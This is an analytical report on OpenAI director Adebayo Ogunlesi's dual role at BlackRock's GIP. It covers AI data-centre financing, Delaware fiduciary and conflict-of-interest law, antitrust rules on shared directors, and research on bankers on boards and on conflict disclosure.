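On 6 March, just before the BlackRock summit, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had dropped an expansion at Abilene after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Reuters' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) put the planned expansion at about 600 megawatts.

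The companies gave a different account. Katti said the same day that OpenAI would put the capacity at other sites it was developing in several states, according to Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026). Oracle replied that work at Abilene was on track and that it had finished leasing sites for a further 4.5 gigawatts, according to the trade publication Capacity. Neither statement rules out a disagreement over financing. Gardizy found in *The Real Reason OpenAI Walked Away From an Oracle Stargate Expansion* that OpenAI had turned the expansion down several weeks before the news broke. So OpenAI probably chose to go elsewhere, but it is unclear how much the cost of financing influenced that choice.

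Meta considered leasing the space from Crusoe, the site's developer, and Nvidia helped the talks along. By 27 March Microsoft was taking over what appears to be the same project, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*. This supports the investors' view that a well-placed site with power keeps its value even if a particular AI company walks away. But it happened during a severe shortage, whereas the fund in the worked example gets into trouble when its tenant leaves while everyone else is cutting back too.

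A change of plan can cost a power company more. Argus Media notes that Texas utilities have to decide how many lines to build for data centers whose owners may move a project to another state. If a data center never comes, the utility's other customers may have to pay for the lines, unless the utility's contract charges the data center for the unused capacity.

### The "backstop" and Nvidia's guarantee

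In November 2025, Friar told a Wall Street Journal conference that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips. She said a federal guarantee, which she called a "backstop", would lower the cost of borrowing. Many people took this as an advance request for a bailout. Within a day, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop and that the word had muddied her point. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

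Friar was right about the economics. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on the $12 billion of building debt in the example from 7% to 5%, the owner would save about $160 million a year. Lenders would accept the lower rate because the guarantor had taken on the risk that the tenant could not pay.

Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments at the Ohio project, according to a securities filing that Axios reported and Constantin cites. At the example's prices, that would cover about five and a half years of rent and electricity for eight gigawatts.

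Guaranteeing the lease helps Nvidia because it makes the data center easier to finance, and the building will presumably be full of Nvidia's chips. To the building's owner and lenders, a promise from Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, is worth much more than one from OpenAI, which loses $10 billion a quarter. But the guarantee is most likely to be needed if AI demand collapses, and Nvidia would then have to pay OpenAI's rent while its own chip sales and the value of its OpenAI shares were falling.

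### The Bank of England's warning and the investors' case

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026, described the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one area was becoming more likely to spread to others. It also said that AI investment was supporting global growth, and judged that recent market swings had done little damage elsewhere.

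Most of the Bank of England's figures concern hyperscalers, the very large technology companies that run cloud services. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the main ones. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds for AI this year, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It puts their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments (promises, such as future rent, that a company does not count as debt) at more than $4 trillion. Special purpose vehicles, companies set up to own a single project, do much of the borrowing, while a hyperscaler supports the loan with a lease or a guarantee. The Bank warned that these arrangements could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

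Something similar happened on a small scale eight days later, on 4 December, when shares in CoreWeave fell by 12% after news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. Nvidia's shares fell by 8%, though its chief executive had also just had a difficult Senate hearing. One day's trading proves little, but investors clearly think that weak token sales at OpenAI hurt CoreWeave too.

Investors in AI infrastructure reply that demand exceeds supply and that contracts protect them. In September OpenAI still felt "very short" of compute, according to a source quoted by 鲍 and 张 (translated), and Nvidia's chief executive said that supply could meet only about 70% of demand. Both companies have reasons to talk up demand. However, OpenAI's business customers doubled their spending in the third quarter, and Microsoft spent money on its quick move in Abilene. In July 2025 Fink said that a "golden age" for infrastructure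 was beginning. GIP had just closed a $25.2 billion fund, which he described as the largest of its kind. People whose job is to assess such risks evidently found the case convincing.

Some of the contracts are much safer than others, so they deserve less confidence as a group. Mergers & Acquisitions' *AI's Infra Boom Enters Its Underwriting Phase* (2026) reports that investors have begun to separate finished data centers with signed tenants from speculative projects that may never get power. Bernstein sees little near-term risk for the large cloud companies, but more risk, once the shortage of compute eases, for specialists that rely on expensive borrowing and continuous demand. CoreWeave, the best-known specialist, spent $5.7 billion more cash than it took in during the second quarter, while holding about $104 billion of orders.

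How much a slump at OpenAI would hurt GIP depends on GIP's tenants. A fund that leases buildings to Microsoft or Amazon would probably come through with little harm, but one that leases to a heavily indebted specialist cloud company serving OpenAI might not. GIP does not appear to have published how much of its data center rent comes from each kind of tenant, or how much ultimately depends on OpenAI. Ogunlesi presumably knows the breakdown by tenant because he runs GIP, and as a director of OpenAI he is better placed than most landlords to estimate how much of the rent depends on it.

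## What the law asks of a director with duties to two companies

Ogunlesi may lawfully run GIP while sitting on OpenAI's board. American company law lets directors work elsewhere, even for a firm that wants the company's business. The conflict-of-interest rules apply mainly when the two companies' interests conflict over a particular decision. BlackRock, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group are all Delaware corporations, so Delaware law covers most of his duties.

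### Loyalty to two companies

A director owes a company care and loyalty. Care means getting properly informed before deciding. Loyalty means keeping the company's secrets and, when acting for the company, putting its interests ahead of the director's own and those of any other employer.

In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a director of two companies owes full loyalty to each. A conglomerate called Signal owned just over half of UOP and wanted the rest. Two Signal executives who also sat on UOP's board used UOP's information to write a study for Signal, which concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. Signal offered $21, and UOP's other directors never saw the study. The court said such a conflict could be handled by having independent people negotiate the deal or by keeping the shared director out of it completely.

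*Weinberger* was mostly about how directors handled information, which is also the main danger for Ogunlesi. If he told GIP the highest rent OpenAI would pay, he would breach his duty to OpenAI even if he later abstained from the vote.

A related rule stops directors from taking business opportunities that belong to the company. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), the president of a candy company had to give up his shares in Pepsi-Cola, a business he had built with the candy company's money and staff. Delaware courts ask whether the company could afford the opportunity, whether it was in the company's line of business, whether the company had some claim to it or expectation of getting it, and whether taking it would put the director in conflict with the company. Directors are safest offering the opportunity to the board first, though the courts don't always require it.

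Sites with a power supply are the most likely example here, since both OpenAI and GIP's data center companies want them. If Ogunlesi learned at an OpenAI board meeting that a site was for sale and GIP bought it first, OpenAI would have a good claim against him. If OpenAI had already turned the site down, as it did with the Abilene expansion, GIP would be freer to take it, but he still could not tell GIP about that decision before it was public. There is no sign that he did anything like this.

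A Delaware company may give up its claim to certain kinds of opportunity in advance, and companies often do so for directors who work at investment firms. It is unclear whether OpenAI has done this for Ogunlesi.

### How a board can approve a conflicted deal

Section 144 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* covers deals between a company and its directors, or between the company and another organization where a director works or has a financial interest. It protects directors from damages and court orders over the conflict if the deal meets any one of three conditions:

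1. The directors without an interest in the deal approve it, in good faith and without gross negligence, after all members of the board or committee know the important facts about the deal and the conflicted director's part in it.
2. The shareholders without an interest approve it in an informed and free vote.
3. The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

Under the first condition, a majority of all the disinterested directors then serving must vote in favor, so an absence counts as a "no". OpenAI Group seems to have had seven directors in March 2026, so if only Ogunlesi had an interest in a deal, four of the other six had to approve it. The board now probably has nine members. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site, counted 11 Foundation directors in October and found that all but Kolter and Christiano also sat on the company's board. With nine members, the same deal would need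 five votes from the other eight.

Section 144 does not require a conflicted director to recuse himself. He may count toward the quorum, take part in the discussion and vote, as long as enough disinterested directors also vote in favor. Directors often recuse themselves anyway, because doing so makes the approval easier to defend and keeps them away from information that the other side could use. OpenAI's policy may well require recusal.

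A director is disinterested if he is not a party to the deal, has no material interest in it and has no material relationship with someone who has such an interest. A director's interest or relationship is material if it "would reasonably be expected to impair the objectivity of the director's judgment". Employment is one of the relationships listed. The test applies to each deal separately, so Ogunlesi could be disinterested when OpenAI buys software but interested when it chooses a landlord.

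OpenAI's planned stock market listing would give the "independent" label more legal weight. If a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence test, Delaware courts must presume that he is disinterested in any deal to which he is not personally a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome that presumption. Ogunlesi might pass the exchange's test even if OpenAI rented from a GIP fund. His right to a share of that fund's profits is the kind of fact that could overcome the presumption, but a challenger would first have to learn of it.

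### What changed in March 2025

The current wording of section 144 dates from Senate Bill 21, which Delaware's governor signed on 25 March 2025. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2025) shows the old and new text together. The old version provided only that a properly approved deal was not void just because a director had a conflict, and shareholders could still sue the directors for breaching their duties. The new version rules out damages and court orders against directors if the deal meets one of the conditions.

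The change matters less for someone like Ogunlesi than for a controlling shareholder. Delaware courts already deferred to most board decisions under the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors were well informed and acted in good faith. Faegre Drinker (2025) explains that a challenger can overcome that presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved the deal had an interest in it or were not independent of someone who did. One conflicted director out of seven would not usually be enough, unless he hid his interest or dominated the others.

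The same bill narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records, but they can still ask for board minutes, the papers directors received and the questionnaires in which directors declare their outside ties. A shareholder needs a proper purpose, and the company can insist on confidentiality. An OpenAI investor might therefore learn whether Ogunlesi withdrew from a decision but not be free to tell anyone. Private companies often ask their investors to waive inspection rights, and OpenAI may have done so.

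### *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy*

The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the new law on 27 February 2026, twelve days before the BlackRock summit. The case arose after Clearway Energy, Inc., a listed power company, bought an interest in an Idaho wind farm from its majority shareholder, Clearway Energy Group. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Certification of Questions of Law* (2025), an independent committee approved the April 2024 purchase, but the shareholders did not vote on it. Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder, sued in May 2025, alleging that the company had overpaid.

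The missing vote mattered because of an April 2024 ruling in a case about Match Group, the dating app company. Under that ruling, a controlling shareholder got the court's full deference only if both an independent committee and the other shareholders approved the deal. Under the new law either approval is enough, except when the controller takes the company private. The law also applies to earlier deals, except those challenged in cases already pending on 17 February 2025, as Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) notes. It therefore covered the wind farm deal and covers nearly everything OpenAI's board has done since Ogunlesi joined.

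Rutledge argued that the law unconstitutionally took power from the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's business disputes, and destroyed claims that shareholders already had. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. According to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2026), it reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear such cases, and that the legislature had only changed how that court reviewed them and what relief it could grant. It also reasoned that shareholders had no vested right to have the old law continue. The Supreme Court did not decide whether Clearway had paid too much.

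Clearway's reported link to GIP is real. GIP bought control of the company, then called NRG Yield, in August 2018, and the name changed to Clearway the same day, according to Akin Gump (2018), one of its law firms. In May 2022 the French energy company TotalEnergies agreed to buy half of GIP's stake for $1.6 billion (Poole, 2022, *TotalEnergies Buys Half of GIP's stake in Clearway for $1.6B*). Bloomberg Government's *BlackRock Joint Venture Targeted by Corporate Overhaul Challenge* (2025) describes Clearway Energy Group, the main defendant, as a joint venture of the two firms and puts the wind farm deal at $117 million.

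A company that GIP half owned helped establish that the law protecting conflicted deals is valid. The case has limited relevance to Ogunlesi, because Rutledge did not sue him, GIP or BlackRock, and BlackRock did not yet own GIP when Clearway bought the wind farm. It also concerned a controlling shareholder, and BlackRock is not one at OpenAI. Private equity lobbyists supported the bill, but Bloomberg Government does not name GIP among the bill's backers.

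### What OpenAI's form changes

Because OpenAI Group is a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' returns against its mission and other people's interests. They may favor public goals even at the expense of sales or profit, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explains.

This freedom can make favoritism harder to prove. If an ordinary company passed over the cheapest data center, its shareholders could ask why. OpenAI's directors could answer that a more expensive one served the mission better. Shareholders who want to sue over how directors struck this balance must also hold at least 2% of the company while it is private. In March that was about $17 billion of OpenAI shares, far more than BlackRock's funds bought. (The 2% rule does not cover ordinary claims of disloyalty.)

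The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its public beneficiaries, as OpenAI agreed in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (October 2025). According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general represents those beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Ogunlesi therefore has to consider a large lease both as a director of a company that wants cheap compute and as a director of a charity that should ask whether more compute serves its purpose.

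On safety and security matters, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. A lease or a share sale would not usually count as such a matter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that the rule does not cover other decisions in which commercial interests could conflict with the mission.

The two attorneys general also set conditions on independence and conflicts. Delaware's press release doesn't mention conflict policies, but Not For Private Gain (2026) cites a matching paragraph in the state's full statement.

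| Condition | What was publicly known by autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A majority of the company's directors must be independent | Only Altman is a manager; OpenAI had not published the full test it applies to the others |
| "Robust" conflict of interest policies | OpenAI had not disclosed the details |
| Committees on audit and risk, pay, and nominations, with only independent members | OpenAI had not confirmed that they exist or who sits on them |
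| At least two Foundation directors who are not also company directors | Met in September, when Christiano joined Kolter |
| Yearly training on their duties for directors who sit on both boards | No public confirmation |

Under California's broad definition, an independent director cannot be an employee or manager and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". Read literally, that could exclude Ogunlesi. But OpenAI Group's own board decides who qualifies, so outsiders learn only the result.

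OpenAI can keep its majority of independent directors without counting Ogunlesi as one. It needs five of nine, and it has seven besides him and Altman. It could reclassify him without breaking the agreement, though he would then have to leave any of the three committees he sits on. Not For Private Gain objects that a majority of the directors are "entangled" with OpenAI's business. The two bankers who joined in July, for example, run companies that OpenAI features on its website as customers.

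The agreement could also limit the protection in section 144, because that section does not bar challenges to a deal that violates a company's agreement with a government authority. If OpenAI approved a GIP lease without the conflict policy it had promised California, a challenger could try to use this exception.

### Competition law and Microsoft's observer seat

Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 federal antitrust law, bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size. The ban is meant to stop rivals from coordinating or sharing plans through a common director, but a violation doesn't require proof that they did so.

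Section 8 of the Clayton Act probably does not apply to Ogunlesi, because BlackRock manages money and OpenAI sells AI. Two companies can have opposed interests, as a landlord and tenant do, without being competitors. Section 8 could apply if OpenAI began renting out data center space in competition with GIP's companies. Even then, there is an exemption if the competing sales are less than 2% of either corporation's total, and it is debatable whether the sales of a company owned by a GIP fund would count as BlackRock's.

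Section 8 could also apply if BlackRock put one of its people on the board of another AI developer. Antitrust officials have argued that a firm breaks Section 8 when it sends different representatives to the boards of two competitors. BlackRock's funds own shares in Anthropic, but owning shares does not by itself give BlackRock a board seat.

Microsoft's position was different because it sells AI products that compete with OpenAI's. It received a nonvoting observer seat on OpenAI's board after Altman's return in November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024. Microsoft said the new board had made significant progress and the observer role was no longer needed. Competition authorities in the United States, Britain and the European Union were examining its partnership with OpenAI at the time. This pressure very probably contributed to the decision, though Microsoft did not give it as a reason. Apple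 had reportedly been about to take a similar seat but did not. Three weeks after giving up its seat, Microsoft listed OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report.

A board observer has no vote but hears what the directors hear. In January 2025, US antitrust officials argued in a filing in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that competitors cannot avoid section 8 by using observers. The concern about what a person hears in the boardroom applies to Ogunlesi more directly than section 8 itself does.

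The venture capitalist Reid Hoffman's resignation from OpenAI's board in March 2023 is a closer precedent. He said he wanted to avoid conflicts with the AI companies that he and his firm, Greylock, invest in, and he chose to resign rather than recuse himself repeatedly. Nothing obliges Ogunlesi to do the same, but his firm also has investments in OpenAI's competitors and suppliers.

### Ogunlesi interviews Altman

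Neither company approved a deal during the interview, so section 144 did not apply and Ogunlesi had no board decision to recuse himself from. Company law did not require him to tell the audience about either job, though it would have been good practice to mention both.

His duty of loyalty still applied to what he said. He could not reveal what he had learned in OpenAI's boardroom or use the stage to help BlackRock at OpenAI's expense. If either company requires directors to clear public appearances, he also had to tell that company beforehand.

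Securities law is relevant because OpenAI was still raising money on 11 March and Ogunlesi asked about the funding round. US anti-fraud rules cover misleading statements in connection with a sale of shares, including shares in a private company. Ogunlesi mostly asked questions, so Altman's answers carried the greater legal risk.

### BlackRock's funds buy OpenAI shares

OpenAI's board has to authorize new shares, so this is a corporate decision. Ogunlesi should tell the other directors that he works for BlackRock, that he owns a large stake in it, and whether he had any part in arranging the purchase. They would already know the first fact and probably the second, but they might not know the third.

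The law might not treat Ogunlesi as conflicted over a purchase like the one in March. By the earlier estimate, BlackRock's funds bought only about 0.3% of the round. He could probably vote on the round as a whole, as long as he stayed out of discussions about how many shares BlackRock's funds should get. But if BlackRock were negotiating as a lead investor, as the reports in October suggested, its approach could affect the price for everyone, and he should withdraw completely.

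At BlackRock, Ogunlesi should make sure the compliance staff know about his OpenAI seat, and he should have no say in the decision to buy OpenAI shares. The fund managers owe their clients an honest view of whether the price is good. They can ask OpenAI for its financial information like any other investor, but they should not get it from him. A leak would be most serious if the funds bought from OpenAI's employees, who might not know what its directors know. Buying from them with leaked information could amount to insider trading.

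### A GIP data center bids for an OpenAI lease

In this case Ogunlesi would clearly have a conflict. He runs the bidder, and he may be entitled to some of the profits of the fund that owns the building. He should tell OpenAI's directors about both, along with anything he has done to start or shape the deal. If the fund's profits could affect his pay, the directors need at least a rough figure to judge how strong his interest is.

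He should then withdraw from the whole process, starting when OpenAI decides what kind of site it wants, so that he never sees the rival bids. In the earlier one-gigawatt example, the rent was $1.75 billion a year. If inside knowledge let GIP charge 2% more, OpenAI would pay an extra $35 million a year, or $525 million over 15 years.

Ogunlesi would find it harder to withdraw at GIP than at OpenAI. OpenAI's other directors can choose a landlord without him, but GIP's staff work for him and normally need senior approval for a large deal. Someone else at BlackRock would have to take over the bid, and he would have to avoid giving even casual advice on it. GIP should also disclose the conflict to the fund's investors, who might worry that he would accept a low rent to please OpenAI. Many funds have a committee of investors that can consent to such conflicts.

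A smaller lease might never reach OpenAI's board. If managers signed it on their own, it would lack the director approval that section 144 protects, and anyone defending the deal would probably have to show that it was fair. The managers would also know that one of OpenAI's directors ran the winning bidder, so a careful company would send even a modest GIP lease to its disinterested directors.

### The case for such directors

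On OpenAI's board, Ogunlesi can tell whether a lease leaves the company with too much risk or whether a lender is asking for unusual terms. He also knows the people who run the big infrastructure funds, and his presence may reassure them. If the law excluded everyone with a stake in the industry, directors would have to rely on managers to explain it and would find those managers harder to challenge. Delaware law instead permits the conflict and regulates each deal.

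Critics reasonably respond that Ogunlesi's knowledge is most useful when OpenAI is negotiating with an infrastructure investor, which is also when he is most likely to have to recuse himself. Because the other directors see him at every meeting, they may be reluctant to reject his firm's offer even when he is absent. Recusal from individual deals also leaves him free to vote on how much OpenAI should build.

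Public checks are also weak. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to name its independent directors, publish the test it uses and describe how directors have handled divided loyalties. OpenAI could do all of this without revealing the price of a lease. *OpenAI Report Card* raises more concern about other board members. It says that Altman holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and that D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract. Those are more direct personal interests than any publicly known for Ogunlesi.

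OpenAI could get much of Ogunlesi's expertise by hiring him as an adviser on particular deals. He would have no board vote and could see only the papers OpenAI chose to show him. But OpenAI would lose a director who can challenge Altman with some authority on spending.

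## What research finds about financiers on boards and disclosed conflicts

Under Delaware law, OpenAI can handle a conflict like Ogunlesi's by telling the other directors about it and letting them decide. Researchers have tested how well such arrangements work, though never on a case quite like his. Economists have compared companies with and without bankers on their boards. Psychologists have paid people to give biased advice and measured what happened when they had to disclose the bias.

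### Which companies have bankers as directors

A banker who joins a borrower's board serves both the lender and the shareholders, whose interests differ. If a risky project succeeds, the shareholders keep the gains, while the lender gets back at most the loan plus interest. Lenders therefore usually prefer more caution than shareholders do.

In *Bankers on Boards* (1999; journal version 2001), Kroszner and Strahan studied which companies accept this conflict. Among 430 of the largest nonfinancial companies in the United States in 1992, 31.6% had a commercial banker on the board, but only 5.8% had one from their main lender. In Japan, 42.8% had a banker from their main lender on the board.

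The authors mostly attribute the difference to American bankruptcy law. If a bank helps run a struggling borrower and uses that position to protect itself, a court can move its claims behind those of other creditors or order it to pay damages. Bankers sat on the boards of large, stable companies with plenty of physical assets and little short-term debt, apparently because this was unlikely to happen there. The chance of having a banker on the board rose with share-price volatility up to about the median, then fell. A somewhat risky company may benefit from a banker's monitoring, but at a very risky one the conflict of interest is too dangerous.

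The bankers had probably joined companies that were already stable, rather than making them stable through their advice. Kroszner and Strahan compared 98 of these companies, in the year each banker joined, with 98 that had no banker, and found that most of the differences already existed. Unlike in Japan, poor results in the preceding years did not make a banker's appointment more likely.

In a later paper, Kroszner and Strahan found that when companies borrowed from a director's own bank, the terms looked similar to those of other loans. They concluded that American bankers avoid conflicts, both in the boards they join and in how they behave afterwards.

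OpenAI's heavy losses make it the kind of company those bankers avoided. But the legal risk that deterred them applies mainly to lenders, and BlackRock is not known to have lent to OpenAI, so the same caution may not constrain Ogunlesi.

### What changed when bankers joined

In *Financial Expertise of Directors* (2007, final version 2008), Güner, Malmendier and Tate studied how companies acted when they had bankers on their boards. Their data cover 282 large listed US companies from 1988 to 2001.

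The researchers first measured how closely a company's investment follows the cash it generates. In their baseline case, each extra dollar of cash was associated with 36 cents more investment. With a commercial banker on the board, the increase was 12 cents smaller. This could be good for shareholders, because a company that can borrow does not have to drop a promising project in a lean year.

However, the change was concentrated in companies that could already borrow easily. Loans were about $347 million larger when a company had a commercial banker on its board. When the director's own bank was one of the lenders, the increase was $911 million at companies with easy access to credit, but only $213 million at companies that were short of it. The first group also had relatively poor investment opportunities. Their return on assets, relative to their industries, was 1.7 percentage points lower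 in the year after borrowing from a director's bank than in the year before. On average, the bankers seem to have helped their banks lend to safe customers that had few good ways to invest the money.

Another explanation is that companies invite bankers to join when they already plan to borrow. Güner and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They compared each company with itself over time, since 104 of the 282 had a banker in some years and not in others. The investment result shrank but survived. The loan result became too imprecise to rely on.
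- They left out each banker's first two years on the board, when a company that had recruited the banker for a particular loan would most likely have taken it. The investment result held.
- They used the banking crisis of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which made bankers less attractive as directors. Companies that happened to fill many seats between 1976 and 1985 ended up with fewer bankers, for reasons that had little to do with their borrowing plans in the 1990s. The investment result appeared again, though only at the weak 10% level of significance. Seats filled in the decade before the crisis did not produce it, which is what one would expect if the crisis was responsible.

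Together these tests make a fairly good case that bankers changed how companies invested. The evidence on loan size is weaker.

The evidence on investment bankers is even weaker, because the authors could not run most of these tests. Companies with an investment banker on the board lost 1.33% of their value in the days around an acquisition announcement, while other companies lost 0.32%. When the authors controlled for more features of the deals, the gap stayed about the same size but was no longer statistically significant.

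Their result on bond fees is more relevant to Ogunlesi. Companies with an investment banker on the board paid underwriters about 11% less than average, but only when the director's own bank was not involved in the deal. If the same pattern held, Ogunlesi's knowledge would save OpenAI money when it bargained with other infrastructure investors, but not with GIP.

Ogunlesi would fall into a different category in this study, executives of financial firms other than banks. They were the most common type of financial expert and had the best record. The study found no sign that these directors distorted borrowing or investment, and investors' reactions to their companies' acquisitions were 0.8 percentage points better. This is mildly reassuring, but the category is broad and, unlike with the bankers, the study did not track whether these directors' firms did business with the companies.

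OpenAI also differs from the companies where bankers had the most effect, which were mature and had good credit. OpenAI spends more cash than it brings in and depends on outside money. In that respect it is closer to the companies where bankers made little difference, though few companies short of credit can raise tens of billions of dollars in a single round.

The two teams reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Kroszner and Strahan looked at the terms of loans, where favoritism would be easy to spot. Güner and colleagues looked mainly at how much companies borrowed and what they did with the money. (In their raw data, loans from a director's bank also cost somewhat more than loans to companies without banker directors, but that comparison does not adjust for risk.) A bank can profit from lending more at an ordinary price. An infrastructure investor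 can likewise profit if OpenAI leases more data centers at ordinary rents, and a check on whether GIP's rent was fair would not detect that benefit.

### Directors who represent investors

Venture capitalists are in some ways a better comparison than bankers. A venture capitalist on a start-up's board owes duties to both the start-up and the venture fund's investors, much as Ogunlesi owes duties to OpenAI and to GIP's investors. The fund usually holds preferred shares, so if someone buys the company, the fund gets its money back first, and the founders and employees, who hold common shares, get what is left.

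These interests conflicted at a start-up called Trados, where common shareholders sued the board after receiving nothing from the company's sale (Bian, Li and Nigro, 2023, *Conflicting Fiduciary Duties and Fire Sales of VC-backed Start-ups*). In 2013 the Delaware Court of Chancery found that six of the seven directors were not disinterested and independent. It still cleared them because, as *Does Trados Matter* (2020) explains, the common shares had been worth nothing before the sale either. Even a badly conflicted board can therefore reach a fair result, but it has to prove in court that the result was fair.

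The ruling also gave researchers a way to test whether the law changes what such directors do. Venture funds typically have to wind up within about 12 years. Bian and colleagues found that when a fund within a year of that age sold a start-up, the price was almost 30% lower than in otherwise similar sales. The discount was about 16% when the fund was two years away. They found a similar discount after accounting for the start-ups' revenue, which they checked because funds might sell their best companies first. The buyers' shares also did unusually well after these deals, which suggests they got a bargain.

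After the *Trados* ruling, funds close to their deadline became less likely to sell. The change occurred among start-ups incorporated in Delaware, where the ruling applies directly, so the threat of a lawsuit probably caused it. As a result of this protection, funds returned cash to their investors more slowly, American venture funds shrank relative to foreign ones, and American start-ups raised less money.

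This is better news for OpenAI than the bank studies, because its directors are subject to the same courts. The comparison is limited because venture capitalists often control a start-up's board, while Ogunlesi is one director among several and BlackRock's funds have no known right to a seat. But like venture funds, GIP's funds eventually have to sell their assets, and a data center with a long lease is easier to sell. If GIP ever sought OpenAI as a tenant, the other directors would be wise to ask how old the fund was.

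It is also hard to predict which way an investor's interest will push a director. In the model in *Don't Go Chasing Waterfalls* (Sanga and Talley, 2024), preferred shareholders are too quick to close companies with low values and too slow to close those with high values. Common shareholders make the opposite mistakes. To predict how a director with ties to an investor will vote, the other directors therefore need to know what kind of claim the investor has and how the company is doing.

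### The coin-jar experiment

The best-known experiment on disclosure comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Cain's dissertation, which has the same main title, describes it in detail. The researchers recruited 147 students. Some, the estimators, guessed how much money was in each of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The others, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. They gave the estimators written suggestions of the jars' values.

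Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth, less for worse guesses, and nothing for a guess more than $5 off. One group of advisers was paid on the same scale, so they had no conflict of interest. The rest earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. For half of these conflicted advisers, a note in large type under the suggestion told the estimator how the adviser was paid.

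| Average per jar | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

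Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate more, raising their suggestions by $4. The estimators did trust the advice less. The gap between suggestion and guess grew by about $2.50, but that was not enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. The estimators ended up earning 21% less than they did without the warning, and the advisers earned 24% more. (Both differences in pay narrowly missed the usual 5% level of statistical significance, but the increase in the estimators' errors did not.)

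Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers who expect others to discount their advice may exaggerate to make up for it. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

A flaw in the experiment was that people tended to underestimate the jars' value, so inflated advice sometimes moved their guesses closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16, but individual guesses varied widely.

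Cain's dissertation describes a second experiment designed to avoid this problem. It involved 261 people and the prices of four real houses, which had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Each adviser stayed with the same estimator for four rounds, which gave advisers some reason to protect their reputations. Advisers also had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,500 on average. Those with a conflict suggested about $236,100 when they did not disclose it and $255,400 when they did.

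Sunita Sah, who studies disclosure, later repeated a house-price experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Advisers again gave more biased advice when they disclosed a conflict of interest. As in the original, there was little sign that disclosure changed recipients' estimates, though in the two studies combined, recipients earned less when advisers disclosed. The effect on advisers therefore looks solid, at least in this setting, but the harm to recipients is less certain.

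### When disclosure helps

Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure could increase or reduce advisers' bias, depending on what people thought the setting demanded. Having to disclose a conflict reminded advisers of the prevailing norm, whether that was to put clients first or to look after themselves. This is moderately encouraging for a boardroom, where directors know that the law requires them to put the company first.

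Competition can also restrain advisers. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. OpenAI has many possible landlords, so GIP would find it hard to oversell a site to a board that had seen other offers.

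Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are skeptical of the more hopeful experiments. They argue that disclosure works best in laboratories where it is unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. Outside the laboratory, many biased people sincerely believe what they say. An infrastructure investor who has spent two decades buying power plants and ports may honestly think OpenAI should build more.

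Evidence from real readers is more favorable to disclosure. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?* examines medical articles. When an author disclosed a conflict after a journal changed its policy, other researchers cited that author's earlier work less. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) report that disclosed conflicts made experts 7% to 16.5% less likely to recommend an article to family doctors. Unlike the estimators, these readers knew the subject, could take their time and had other articles to turn to.

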